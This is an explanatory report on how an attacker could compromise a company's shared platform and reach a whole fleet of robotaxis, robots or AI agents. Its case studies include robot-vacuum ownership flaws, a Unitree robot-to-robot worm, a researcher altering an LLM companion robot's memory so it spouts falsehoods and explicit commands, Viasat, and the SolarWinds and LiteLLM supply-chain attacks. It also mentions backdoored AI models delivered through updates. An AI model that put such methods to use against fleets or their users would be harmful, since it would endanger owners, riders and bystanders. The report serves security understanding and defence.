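# Attacks on a Large Company's AI Platform and the Autonomous Machines That Depend on It

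## Why can one attack reach every unit in a fleet?

Self-driving taxis, delivery vehicles, trucks, drones, warehouse robots and AI programs that act on a user's computer increasingly work in fleets, with one company writing the software, sending out changes and giving the orders. A *unit* is one such machine or program. A *fleet* is all the units that depend on the same company's *platform*, meaning the shared AI model, servers, cryptographic keys and staff tools the company uses to run them. A *compromise* is a state in which somebody unauthorised, or somebody abusing their authority, can read from, stop or steer a unit or the platform itself. The company needs points from which it can reach every unit for its daily work, and one intruder could use those same points to reach the whole fleet without attacking each unit separately.

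The best public counts of fleet size are for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because US law makes it report how many vehicles a safety recall covers. In November 2026 it recalled 4,488 vehicles over two software faults, according to Reuters' *Waymo procède au rappel de plus de 4 000 véhicules*, which cites notices from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes these as all of Waymo's driverless vehicles. A recall six months earlier covered 3,791, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212, but it covers only software that predates a November 2024 release, so it probably understates the fleet's size at the time.

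Neolix, a Chinese maker of driverless delivery vehicles, has a much larger fleet, with more than 16,000 vehicles in 15 countries in February 2026, including over 1,200 in the city of Qingdao, according to *No, The Waymos Are Not Remote Controlled*, an issue of Ride AI's trade newsletter. Aurora, a US trucking firm, has about 30 trucks, with more than 200 driverless ones expected by the end of the year, according to the same issue. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their staff help vehicles remotely. The set of replies begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The replies from Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility don't give a fleet size.

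### What one robotaxi trip depends on

When a rider orders a car through an app, the company's servers pick a vehicle and send it a pickup point and a destination. Cameras, radar and laser sensors then feed computers in the car, which work out what is around it, steer and brake. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) describes Waymo as running tasks that cannot wait on the vehicle and keeping map updates and stored driving data in the cloud, on the company's remote servers. If the car meets an ambiguous scene, it can request advice from a human. If it cannot hold a stable connection, it looks for a place to pull over. Between trips it downloads new maps and software. A robotaxi can therefore drive the next stretch of road on its own, but it needs the company to get through a day's work.

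All the cars in the fleet depend on the same five parts. The first is the model, and identical copies of it have identical faults. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's record of the recall, 100 per cent of the 3,791 vehicles had that defect. This was not an attack, but a weakness that an attacker found in one car's software would be just as widespread.

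The same filing shows how far the update channel reaches, the connection through which a company replaces the software or model on its units and the maps and limits that go with them. Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions for all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the flood incident. An earlier recall covered cars that set off again while a school bus was still showing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected vehicles had the new software by the time that report was filed. Most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so fast delivery did not guarantee a good repair. Fast updates still help safety, but they would be just as useful to an attacker who gained control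 of the channel.

The command channel carries orders such as destinations and stops, as well as advice. Keys and staff accounts control access to both channels. A key is a secret number that lets a car and the company's servers recognise each other. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that it encrypts all traffic between cars and support systems and that both ends prove their identity. Its assistants log in with a hardware-backed second factor, on devices that the company manages, and each account opens only the tools for which its holder has a certificate. May Mobility describes similar checks, plus a rule that blocks expired commands. These checks are sensible, but many cars share them, so a stolen key or a senior account could give access to many cars.

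Outside suppliers are the fifth part. Waymo oversees its assistants in the Philippines through vendor companies. Mobile networks carry the traffic. Competing operators' fleets share hardware and software from one supplier, Nvidia, whose DRIVE AGX computers Yousseef and colleagues call widely used in autonomous vehicles. Nuro is also a supplier, offering its driving system to carmakers and ride services.

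### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, staff advise a unit from a distance while its own software controls its movement, so an attacker who took over an assistant's desk could send the unit bad advice but not drive it directly. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over the link, and an attacker who took over that person's desk could do the same.

In the process Waymo's letter describes, the car sends a request when more context might help, and keeps making its own decisions while it waits. The system matches the request with an available human assistant certified for that kind of question. The assistant answers or draws a suggested path around an obstacle, then becomes available for other requests. The car compares the suggestion with its current sensor data and can take the advice, delay it or reject it. Waymo says that in the vast majority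 of cases the car settles the question before the assistant replies. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way from the US centres and 250 from those abroad, but the full exchange takes seconds, so it is too slow to prevent a collision and is not meant to.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, and its fleet had over 3,000 vehicles at the time of the letter. Roughly half of the assistant workforce is in the Philippines. Waymo keeps its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, but these totals imply about 43 cars per person. That is decent evidence for the company's main claim, because 70 people could not be driving a fleet that covers more than four million miles a week.

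The distinction is less clear in practice than the two definitions suggest. Waymo's remote tool lets a specially trained US employee prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's reply says its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, taking over only at 2 mph or less and from a standstill, and going no faster than 10 mph. They can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. Aurora, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and Zoox all say their staff cannot drive the vehicles at all.

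Aurora concludes that neither staff nor outsiders can take control of a truck on the road, because the design leaves out remote steering, braking and acceleration. That seems right for the command channel, if the design is as Aurora describes it, but it does not follow for the update channel. Software rejects bad advice, so anyone who can replace the software can remove that check. The letters are also the companies' own accounts, and only Waymo's reports an outside audit of remote assistance, by the certification firm TÜV SÜD in 2025.

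### Reading, stopping and steering

Compromise comes in three degrees. An attacker may be able to read data (such as camera views, positions and trip records), stop units, or steer them. Steering here covers anything from changing a destination to taking full control of the wheel. The table lists what an attacker would gain by compromising each shared part, as inferred from the designs described above.

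| Shared part | Reading data | Stopping units | Steering units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Little by itself | Yes, if a planted fault makes units halt | Yes, in whatever the model decides |
| Update channel | Yes | Yes | Yes, including removal of the unit's own checks |
| Command channel | Yes, what staff can see | Yes, by a false order or a cut link | Partly: destinations and refusable advice; at Tesla, slow direct driving |
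| Keys and staff accounts | Whatever the account opens | Often | Only if they open the update channel or a driving tool |
| Outside suppliers | If their staff or servers handle the data | Yes, if units need the service to keep working | Only if their software runs on the unit or feeds its updates |

Stopping units takes the least skill because of a safety feature. When a unit cannot continue, it enters a *safe stop*, such as pulling over and halting. This is the right response for a car that loses contact with the platform, but it also lets an attacker halt many cars by breaking the platform, without understanding how it works. Many robotaxis have already stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Steering units is much harder, because the attacker must either control a part that the unit trusts completely or supply advice good enough to get past the unit's own judgement.

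### The arithmetic of a shared failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when many units fail at once because a part they share has failed. The following example uses invented probabilities, not measured attack rates, to show the effect of sharing a part.

If a fleet has 4,000 units, each with its own separate defences and an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the expected number compromised each year is 4,000 × 0.001 = 4. The number varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 2, and in 99 years out of 100 it is below ten. The chance that all 4,000 are compromised in the same year is 1 in 10 to the power 12,000, which is effectively zero.

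If all 4,000 units instead depend on one platform, and that platform has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the expected number of compromised units is still 0.001 × 4,000 = 4. But in 999 years out of 1,000 there are none, and in the remaining year there are 4,000. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 126. In general, sharing a platform doesn't change the average, but it multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of the number of units, which here is about 63.

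The harm from compromised robotaxis probably grows faster than their number. A recovery crew can fetch four stranded cars in an afternoon, but 4,000 would be waiting for the same crews and the same 70 or so assistants. If 4,000 cars did exactly a thousand times the harm of four, a company that cared only about its long-run average could ignore whether cars were compromised all at once or a few at a time.

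The example also assumes that the platform is as likely to be broken into as a single car. The real chance could be higher, because access to 4,000 vehicles attracts better attackers, or lower, because a company can spend far more on guarding one platform than on guarding each car separately. If that spending cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected number of vehicles compromised each year falls to 0.4, a tenth of the figure for separate defences, but a successful attack still reaches all 4,000.

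### Is uniform software the problem?

Computer-security specialists had this argument about desktop computers long before robotaxis. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) criticized the dominance of Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It argued that an attack threatens a whole society either by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as flight control at an airport, or by cascading from machine to machine. The Nimda and Slammer worms had cascaded because the next computer was very likely to run the software they exploited.

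They argued that backups protect well against random faults, but that adding computers with the same weakness doesn't help if an attack can reach them all. Only variety limits that kind of damage. Waymo counts its four assistance centres, spread over two countries, as hardening against attack. By this reasoning, they protect well against a fire or a cut cable at one site, but poorly against a flaw in the tools that all four use. Freedom to Tinker (2004) adds that common software carries a double "monoculture penalty", because it is a more attractive target and because an infection spreads faster among identical machines.

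Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer the same year in Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*. He argued that airlines standardise their aircraft, rather than fly as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one, because variety costs more to buy, operate and maintain. Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, partly changed his position in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He still thought uniformity dangerous but found three flaws in the case against it. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, networks and defences, which is why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety takes expertise, and one system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by people with less expertise. Third, two systems provide little variety, and each adds weaknesses of its own.

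Office computers end up with different setups because thousands of different people look after them. That is mostly not true of a robotaxi fleet. Waymo owns its vehicles, sets them up itself and can change them all in a day. An attacker also doesn't need a worm that spreads from car to car, because the platform already connects to each one.

The second point carries over rather well, and the 2003 report supports it. Geer and colleagues conceded that a society can protect its unique and valuable targets, because it knows where they are and can concentrate its effort there. A fleet's platform is such a target. The arithmetic partly answers the third point. If the invented fleet is split into two halves that share nothing, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a breach in a year, some breach becomes about twice as likely, but the chance of losing all 4,000 units in one year drops to one in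 a million. This is the argument for compartments, which are parts of a fleet with their own servers and keys, and it holds only to the extent that the compartments really are separate.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposes keeping one product but combining it with automated diversity, in which a program's internal details vary from copy to copy so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. In a fleet, this would help against attacks that exploit a programming error on the units themselves. It would do little against a false order or update that carries the company's valid credentials, because every copy has to accept orders and updates with those credentials.

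## How have outsiders gained control of fleets?

In most of the public cases, the outsider had a valid account or device of their own, and the company's server let them use it on other people's machines. They did not break any encryption or steal a password.

Security engineers distinguish authentication from authorisation. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request. A password, a key or a digital certificate (a signed file that identifies a device) proves that the sender is a known user or a genuine unit. *Authorisation* establishes what that sender may do, which in a fleet mainly means whether the sender may command a particular machine. A hotel that gives key cards only to paying guests, but whose cards open every room, authenticates its guests without checking which rooms they may enter.

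Testers can easily miss the omission because a customer's app normally sends requests only about that customer's own machine. Everything seems to work until somebody sends a request about a machine that isn't theirs.

### Valid callers, other people's machines

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could open their live cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of their owners' homes.

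Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* puts the number of vacuums at 6,700 and says he had full remote control of them. DJI said it had already been working on a fix, and it released updates, though some problems remained at the time, including a way to watch the video without the security PIN. Azdoufal was told of a $30,000 reward. SlashGear also says the episode was not technically a breach, because he got in through a misconfigured access control. That seems too generous to DJI, since a stranger could watch video from other people's machines and steer them, which is a compromise however he got access.

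Shark vacuums, made by the US firm SharkNinja, had the same gap. Each vacuum uses a certificate to identify itself to servers that SharkNinja rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Tom's Hardware, SharkNinja never limited each certificate to its own vacuum, so anyone who took one vacuum's certificate could use it to command others in the same AWS region. Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests systems by trying to break into them, called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026).

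The researcher who found the flaw, who publishes as tokay0, demonstrated it on two vacuums he had bought. He used the certificate from one to take control of the other and, on models with the hardware, could reach the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He also watched one AWS region for 24 hours. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, and that about 674,000 of those machines gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. These figures count machines visible on the network, not hacked machines, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

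SharkNinja took 141 days to patch the flaw after tokay0 reported it privately on 1 March. The company acknowledged the report that month but had not repaired anything by 13 July, when he published, according to CyberInsider. It patched the flaw on 20 July, seven days after he published, so publicity probably played a part. In a statement to Vacuum Wars for its *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), the company said it had "completely addressed" the flaw. It made the repair entirely on its servers, so owners had nothing to install. Although a missing ownership check exposes a whole fleet, the company can fix it for every machine at once.

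Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a talking companion robot that runs on a large language model. In a case from October 2026, Azdoufal, working with The Verge, could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, along with more than 31,000 children's profiles, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). To check the claim, a reporter bought a robot and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

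With the reporter's agreement, he then changed that one robot's memory and the way its model responded. It began calling the reporter Martha, invented a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. After a later change, it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car.

Azdoufal says an attacker could make such changes to every Eiliko at once. He read data from what looks like the whole fleet but controlled only one robot, so his claim about all 68,000 is an inference, though a plausible one because the robots share the same service. Energize Lab also kept some children's photographs and audio recordings at web addresses that anyone could open without authentication. The company would not answer questions about the exposed data, and a fix has not been confirmed.

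### Did anyone ever take control of a Tesla?

The best-known car case dates from 2017, when the security researcher Jason Hughes found flaws in Mothership, the central server through which Tesla communicates with its cars. According to Rankiteo's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control*, a summary of an article in the electric-vehicle publication Electrek, the flaws let him see vehicles' locations and system information. He could also send commands to any Tesla if he knew its vehicle identification number. That number is usually visible through the windscreen, and it identifies the car without verifying who sent the command.

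Hughes, at home in North Carolina, activated Summon on a Tesla in California, a feature that moves a parked car at low speed with nobody in the driver's seat. He reported the flaws, and Tesla patched them overnight and paid him $50,000, far above its usual maximum. An insider with the right staff account would have started with the kind of access Hughes had to find.

In 2016 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, gained control of a Tesla Model S's brakes from 12 miles away. Tesla fixed the flaw within ten days. In early February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told a Senate committee that nobody had ever remotely taken control of one of the company's vehicles. "We have many layers of security in our system," he said. Keen's work contradicts his claim, as does Hughes's demonstration, if the account of it is right.

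Moravy may have meant that no criminal had done it, and neither of these cases shows otherwise, but he didn't say that. A fairly good and accurate answer would have been that researchers had done it and Tesla had fixed what they found. The evidence for the Hughes case comes largely from Hughes himself, through a trade publication, so it is weaker than a court record or a published technical paper. Still, Tesla's overnight repair and unusually large payment would be odd responses to a trivial flaw.

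### Entry through the unit's own connection

The company's server isn't the only way in. Units have their own mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections, and an outsider can try those directly.

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* describes how two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, reached a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system through its mobile connection in 2015, without touching the car or going through a server belonging to its manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler. They then replaced the software on a chip linking the entertainment system to the car's internal network. This was possible because the chip did not use code signing to check who had approved the new software.

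The researchers took control of the Jeep while a reporter for Wired magazine, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a highway. They turned on the wipers and the radio, then cut the transmission so the accelerator stopped working. In a car park, they disabled the brakes. They could also turn the steering wheel, but only in reverse and at low speed.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days of the article. The mobile operator, Sprint, blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected cars even if their owners had done nothing. Repairing the cars was harder because it took a USB stick or a visit to a dealer. Waymo's update channel makes repairs much easier because it can change every vehicle in a day. The Jeep had no such channel for an attacker to misuse, but many cars still had the same weakness in their entertainment systems.

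An attacker who takes control of one car this way doesn't automatically control the rest, because each car has to be attacked separately. Miller and Valasek argued that an attacker could automate the process by having each compromised car search for the next, but they did not build such a system.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, also lacked authentication. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on three serious flaws that Spanish researchers found in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing. The third could cut off the real operator and keep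 them from regaining control.

INCIBE says nobody has reported a solution. An attacker must be on the robot's local network to use the flaws, so they give control of one robot rather than a fleet. Losing control of even one patrol robot at a military base could still be serious, though there is no public report of anyone using the flaws against an owner.

### Can one compromised robot take over the next?

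In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to gain full control of the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and costs about $20,000. The method gives access to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Хакер. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his list of what an intruder could do with that access, such as spying through the camera, planting altered AI models and switching off collision detection.

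The ownership check was missing here too. The robot accepted a first Bluetooth contact from any nearby device but protected its more sensitive functions with a secret key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Unitree's servers gave this key to anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore get the key to a stranger's robot, then use flaws in the robot's own software to take control of it.

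A compromised G1 could then do the same to another G1 within range. Programs that copy themselves like this are called worms. Laflamme's test showed that one robot can compromise another, but it used only two robots in one room, so it gives little evidence of how far the worm would spread.

How far a worm spreads depends mainly on *R*, the average number of further robots each compromised robot takes over before somebody cleans it. One compromised robot leads to about *R*ⁿ new ones in round *n*. If *R* is 2, that is about 1,000 in the tenth round, while if *R* is 0.5, the chain usually dies out after one or two robots. Most G1s in a university laboratory have no other G1 nearby, which keeps *R* below one. In a warehouse with dozens of them, *R* could be well above one until the worm ran out of robots in range. Nobody has measured *R*, and a test with two robots can't measure it because there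 is only one robot left to infect.

This worm also needed the platform at each step, because each new robot had its own key, which came from Unitree's servers. Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026, and Laflamme says this breaks the exact sequence he demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier.

The flaws inside the robots took longer to address. In late August, The Hacker News could not find firmware confirmed to fix them. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself. He praised Unitree's handling of his report, which compares favorably with SharkNinja's.

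Coverage of the case has sometimes gone beyond the evidence. Paganini describes access to any G1 within Bluetooth range, but Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and no one has confirmed these flaws on other Unitree robots. They were not the first of their kind, however. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) covers an earlier flaw that its finders also said could spread from robot to robot. (Software agents can pass on a compromise as well, through the messages they exchange.)

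### Deliberate disruptions

Researchers carried out the takeovers in the cases so far. The clearest example of a hostile outsider using a company's own platform against all its customers involves satellite modems, which depend on a central operator much as fleets of autonomous machines do.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. According to Viasat's account, published the next month, the intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access system and moved into the part of the network that staff used to manage modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at the same time, overwriting data the modems needed to get online.

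Viasat said that the modems' hardware was undamaged and that a factory reset could restore them, so "destroyed", the word usually used, is slightly too strong. In practice, many customers were left with a modem that didn't work, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. In May 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. The German manufacturer Enercon also lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity on their own. Losing the connection would be more disruptive for a robotaxi that needs its company's support to keep operating.

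The Viasat intruders sent commands to modems from the operator's management network, and an attacker on a robotaxi platform would presumably want to do the same. The modems were built to accept commands from that network, so the intruders did not have to find a weakness in each one. An ownership check on customers' accounts would not have stopped commands that came from the operator's own systems.

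Attackers can also hit many identical machines without a central platform. Saboteurs disrupted refrigeration at some 700 French supermarkets, and France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). France's cyber-emergency team found the same brand of refrigeration controller among the compromised equipment. The manufacturer has published no fixes for that line since March.

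Outsiders can disrupt a fleet without breaking into the company's systems. On 1 September 2022, somebody placed false orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. The taxis had human drivers, who followed the app's directions just as a driverless car would have. People claiming to speak for the hacker collective Anonymous took credit. Yandex said that its security staff had stopped an attempt to disrupt its service with bulk orders, and that it had improved its detection of such attempts. Public accounts do not establish that the people responsible took control of Yandex's servers.

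The Waymo version was a prank. In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, got 50 people to each order a robotaxi to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at the same moment. Fifty cars arrived and nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each participant a $5 no-show fee, about $250 in total. Despite its title, de Boer's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* describes ordinary use of the app and no hacking.

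Waymo responded by refusing all rides within two blocks until the next morning. This worked, but it also denied service to real customers in the area, so somebody who wanted to keep robotaxis away from a particular place could have counted the response as a success. Authentication and authorisation don't help much, because everyone involved had a valid account and was entitled to order a car. The operator has to look at the orders together to notice that 50 cars going to one dead end is strange.

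### From a disclosed flaw to an attack

A disclosed flaw is a weakness that somebody has found and described, while an attack is the use of a weakness against the owner's wishes. Reports of robot flaws often give the number of machines that share the weakness, which can be several thousand times the number that anyone affected. The table gives both numbers, listing intrusions by researchers first and deliberate disruptions second.

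| Case | Units actually affected | Units said to be within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Researchers' test cars | About 1.4 million recalled |
| Tesla, 2017 | One car moved | Any Tesla whose identification number was known |
| DJI, 2026 | Unclear | 6,700 to 7,000 |
| Shark, 2026 | One vacuum commanded through another's certificate | About 674,000 gave the relevant reply in one region |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Four taken over; spread tried between two | Unknown |
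| Energize Lab, 2026 | One altered; data from apparently 68,000 readable | 68,000, for altering |
| Yandex, 2022 | Dozens of taxis misdirected | Unknown |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Unknown |
| Waymo prank, 2025 | 50 cars summoned | Unknown |

Researchers deliberately keep the numbers in the middle column small, because taking over 68,000 strangers' robots to prove fleet-wide control would be illegal and dangerous. The small numbers are therefore weak evidence against the larger claims. They still leave real doubts, because a test on one robot can't show whether the server limits how fast one caller can send commands, or whether the company would notice after the first hundred.

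Many reported flaws are never demonstrated. Finite State (2026), a company that sells security services for connected devices, used language models to search the built-in software of 35 devices, including routers, industrial controllers and car electronics. After a first sorting, 802 possible flaws remained of a kind that would let an outsider run commands. The team could demonstrate 68, or about 8 per cent. Some of the others may be real but hard to trigger, but a headline based on the 802 would still have been badly misleading.

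Attackers use only a small share of the flaws in public catalogues. Clubic reports that the US security firm VulnCheck puts this share at around 1.4 per cent and says it is stable. But the number of catalogued flaws passed 100,000 in 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. At a constant share, attackers would be using roughly twice as many flaws. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

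In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used AI-assisted testing to find 38 flaws in three consumer robots. They argue that finding such flaws no longer takes deep knowledge of robotic systems. Azdoufal's experience with his vacuum supports this, since he wasn't looking for a flaw. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a robot-security firm, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

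The best count of robot flaws so far comes from an open database launched on 2 December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. The database covers published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., its first analysis has 255 records specifically about robots. An attacker could use 167 of them (65.5 per cent) over a network, with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but presents this as its own assessment, not a count of proven attacks.

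Only 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8 per cent) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the other flaws may also have been fixed, because a company can repair a flaw quietly or release a patch that nobody outside has tested, as with the G1 firmware. An owner checking whether a robot is safe to use still has only about an even chance of finding a confirmed answer, which is poor for machines that move around people.

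These percentages are shares of records, so a record for a laboratory prototype counts as much as one for a vacuum in a million homes. They also depend on which robots researchers chose to examine. The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and the researchers behind VicOne's own laboratory organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the village's CTFtime page. VicOne benefits if robots look insecure, but the database is open, so others can check the entries.

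The database may well undercount the flaws that matter most for fleets. A flaw in a robot's software usually gets a public catalogue number, because owners need to know which version to install. A company can fix a missing ownership check on its own servers without telling anyone, and flaws of this kind often get no number. tokay0 had to apply for one himself after SharkNinja let the standard 90-day disclosure period run out.

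## Could an attacker send every unit a false update?

Yes, but breaking into the server that sends out updates should not be enough. The attacker usually also needs the company's digital signature on the false software, so they must steal the signing key or corrupt the software before the company signs it. A false update replaces a unit's software, while false orders like those in the Viasat attack can only make the unit do what its software already allows.

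An update goes through five steps. A *build server* turns the engineers' source code into the file that units run. The company signs the file, and its servers distribute it. Each unit checks the signature and then installs the file. The company can send out an AI model the same way, but training may already have given the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on.

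### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called the file's hash. One common function, SHA-256, gives 256 binary digits whether the file holds one word or a robotaxi's entire driving system. The same file always has the same hash, and changing one character changes about half of the digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. Guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number.

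A unit can hash the file it receives and compare the result with the hash the company published. This detects a damaged download, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls the server, because the attacker can replace the published hash too. A *digital signature* solves this. The company makes a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it puts in every unit. Only someone with the private key can sign a hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

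RSA, a widely used method, does this with remainders. In a toy example, the company multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33, and from them derives a public exponent of 3 and a private exponent of 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signature is the remainder after dividing 4⁷ = 16,384 by 33, which is 16. The unit divides 16³ = 4,096 by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash, so it accepts the file. If an attacker alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the unit rejects the file.

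Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private exponent. Real RSA keys commonly use a product 2,048 bits long, or more than 600 decimal digits, and nobody has publicly shown how to split one. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used the company's Claude model in September 2026 to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. By the usual formula for the best publicly known method, splitting a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times more work.

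### What an attacker needs at each step

At the build step, the attacker has to change the source code, the build server or an outside component used in the build. The company then signs the result without knowing it has been altered.

To sign a false update, the attacker needs the private key or a way to get the company's equipment to use it. Many companies keep these keys in a hardware module that never releases them. This prevents theft, but an intruder who controls the machine that sends files to the module may still be able to get a false file signed.

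An attacker who controls only the distribution server can send any file to any unit but can't sign it, so the units should refuse it. The attacker can still withhold a repair or send an old version that has a genuine signature but a known flaw. Units can guard against this by refusing older version numbers and treating update information as invalid after an expiry date.

To defeat the signature check on the unit, an attacker has to change the unit's stored public key or exploit a flaw in the checking code. The chip that Miller and Valasek reprogrammed on the 2015 Jeep did not check signatures. At installation, an attacker would have to swap the file after the unit had checked it. Attacks on the check or the installation generally require access to each unit, while an attack on the build or the signing key can reach the whole fleet.

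### When the company signs the attacker's code

The best-known case of a corrupted build happened at SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Intruders put a program on its build server that replaced one source file with an altered version while Orion was being built, then restored the original. Engineers who looked at the stored source code would therefore have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered software and distributed it as a normal update from March 2020.

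Everything after the build worked as designed, so the corrupted file had a genuine signature and customers' computers accepted it. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, so they used only a small part of their access. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020, about nine months after the first corrupted update.

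On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM lets programs send requests to many companies' language models in one format. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts its downloads at over 95 million a month, though that figure includes automated installations.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Attackers compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM releases. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and private keys and sent them to the attackers. They also installed a program, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that contacted an outside server for further instructions, according to OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential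 harvesting malware* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

The attackers needed only the publishing token, so they did not have to corrupt LiteLLM's source code or its builds. The software that customers downloaded did not match the public source code, but most installers do not compare the two. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats a notice from LiteLLM's developers saying that customers who used the official packaged version were safe. That version uses exact, specified releases of its components, so it did not pick up the new ones.

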